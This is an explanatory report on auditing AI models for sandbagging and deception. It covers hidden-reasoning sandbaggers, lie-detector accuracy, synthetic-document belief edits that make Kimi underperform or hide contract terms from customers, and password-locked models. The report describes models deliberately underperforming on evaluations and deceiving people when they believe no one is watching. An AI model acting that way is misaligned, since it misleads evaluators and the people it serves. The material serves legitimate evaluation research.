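For *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute trained models that kept their plans out of their answers but not out of their reasoning. One of them, the Maths Sandbagger, does badly on maths questions in English but normally in any other language. Translation should restore its score, but refusal training that covered only English would produce the same recovery. The model's reasoning is more informative, because it wrote there about underperforming 94% of the time on new maths problems unlike those in its training.

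The same study tested four lie detectors. On models prompted to lie, the two that use internal states and the one that uses word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the trained models, this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth, a judge that read the reasoning, reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples where the reasoning showed the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

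### Changing what a model believes about the test

A model may react to a warning because it believes it, or because it has learned to respond to certain words. Haroen and colleagues separated these possibilities by changing a model's beliefs while keeping the warning the same. They changed the beliefs with *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on many invented documents that treat a chosen claim as true.

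The sandbagging test used Kimi K2.6 on ordinary data-analysis questions. The system prompt gave the model the goal of helping as many users as possible and instructed it to underperform secretly on tests of dangerous abilities, because it would be modified if it scored high. In one condition, the model received only the question, and in the other it also received a note that the question was part of such a test and that it had to score low to remain in use.

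Before the extra training, Kimi deliberately underperformed on 43% of the questions with the note. The figure was not higher because Kimi doubted the note in its reasoning in about half of its responses, and in those cases it nearly always answered honestly. When it accepted the note, it nearly always underperformed.

The researchers then trained the model on documents describing the invented test as real and its consequences as serious. The rate of underperformance rose to 96% with the note and stayed at zero without it. Across six prompts that changed the setting, the form of the note or both, the combined rate rose from 47% to 86%.

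The note's wording did not change, so wording alone can't explain the rise from 43% to 96%. However, the prompt gave Kimi both the goal and the instruction to act on it, so the experiment does not show that Kimi would sandbag without them.

An auditor who sees a suspiciously low score would want to shift the belief the other way and check whether performance returns. The documents could describe the test as having no consequences, or a low score as leading to retraining. In another experiment, Haroen and colleagues trained Kimi to believe that nobody was monitoring its conversations. When Kimi then played a sales assistant with a hidden goal, it concealed unfavourable contract terms from a customer in 90% of conversations, up from 11% before the training.

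The extra training can damage a model or give it a tendency it did not have before. The researchers checked for this on a different model and task. After training on documents about an unrelated subject, the rate of bad behaviour was 16%, not clearly different from the 9% before training. Training on the relevant documents raised it to 33%. The researchers did not run the same checks in the sandbagging experiment. If the extra training changes nothing, the model may still be underperforming deliberately, because the training may have failed to change its belief.

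### What intent requires

Philosophers often explain intention in terms of reasons. On this view, a model fails a test on purpose if it fails because it expects failure to further one of its aims. Reacting to the word "evaluation" is not enough unless the reaction depends on what the model expects to happen.

An auditor can test this by adding notes that are equally long and use nearly the same words but describe different consequences. The scores here are invented:

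| Note before the questions | Model trying to avoid retraining | Fixed reaction to the word "retraining" | Fixed reaction to any sign of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A high score on this test leads to retraining." | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| "A low score on this test leads to retraining." | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| "No score on this test has any consequences." | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Only the model trying to avoid retraining responds differently to the first two notes. Tice and colleagues made this comparison in their experiment with Mistral Large, in which the control note said that poor performance would prevent deployment.

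Even that pattern has a simpler explanation. The model may treat the first note as a hint about what the user wants and try to oblige. Evaluators could add a further note that retraining will happen whatever the score. If the model is underperforming to avoid retraining, its score should then rise, because it no longer has a reason to fail. If the score stays low, the model probably has a different aim or is following a habit.

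Sceptics can point out that researchers have supplied much of the apparent scheming themselves, as in the two studies from *Lessons from a Chimp* described earlier. Haroen and colleagues found no natural examples and had to write the goal into Kimi's prompt, and Chaudhary needed a warning optimised for its effect. Language models are also trained on many stories about machines that fear being switched off, and may be continuing such a story. Similarly, Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models trained to lie and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about, so some may have learned only a conditioned response.

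An explanation in terms of goals is still useful if it correctly predicts what a model will do in new situations. Kimi's underperformance followed its belief about the test even when the setting and the form of the note changed, which we would not expect if it were only reacting to particular words. Tice and colleagues also cite research in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperformed without being told to because it aimed to remain helpful, a goal it had acquired in training. Even if a model is only playing a role, its low score will mislead an evaluator just as much.

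Sceptics have the stronger case on how often models scheme unprompted, because most of the evidence comes from situations designed to produce scheming. But experiments that vary the stated consequences of a score show that some models can adjust their performance in response. An auditor can report that a score depended on those consequences without deciding whether the model has intentions in the human sense.

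### The developer's intent and the model's

Sandbagging can start with the developer or with the model, and each possibility needs its own evidence. A developer can deliberately train a password-locked model, which fails a regulator's test unless the prompt contains the password. The model may be following a fixed rule with no goal. If so, changing what the prompt says about the consequences of a high or low score would not affect its performance, and an auditor who relied on that check would miss the developer's deception.

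Evidence of whether anyone at the developer planned the low score comes mainly from outside the model, such as from training data, internal instructions and records of who knew which questions the regulator would use. An auditor can also compare versions of the model from different stages of training to find when the score fell and decide which records to request. If it fell after a round of training on wrong answers to biology questions, the auditor can ask who chose those answers and why.

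The model may also underperform strategically without its developer intending it. The training records might then contain nothing suspicious, even though the score changes with the consequences described in the prompt. It is also possible that neither the developer nor the model intended the low score, as when shallow unlearning leaves a model giving wrong answers. In the opening example, the 2% probability of deliberate underperformance covered both the developer's intent and the model's. An auditor who plans to use the consequence test should give each its own starting probability, because a negative result is evidence against a strategic model but almost no evidence about whether the developer is dishonest.
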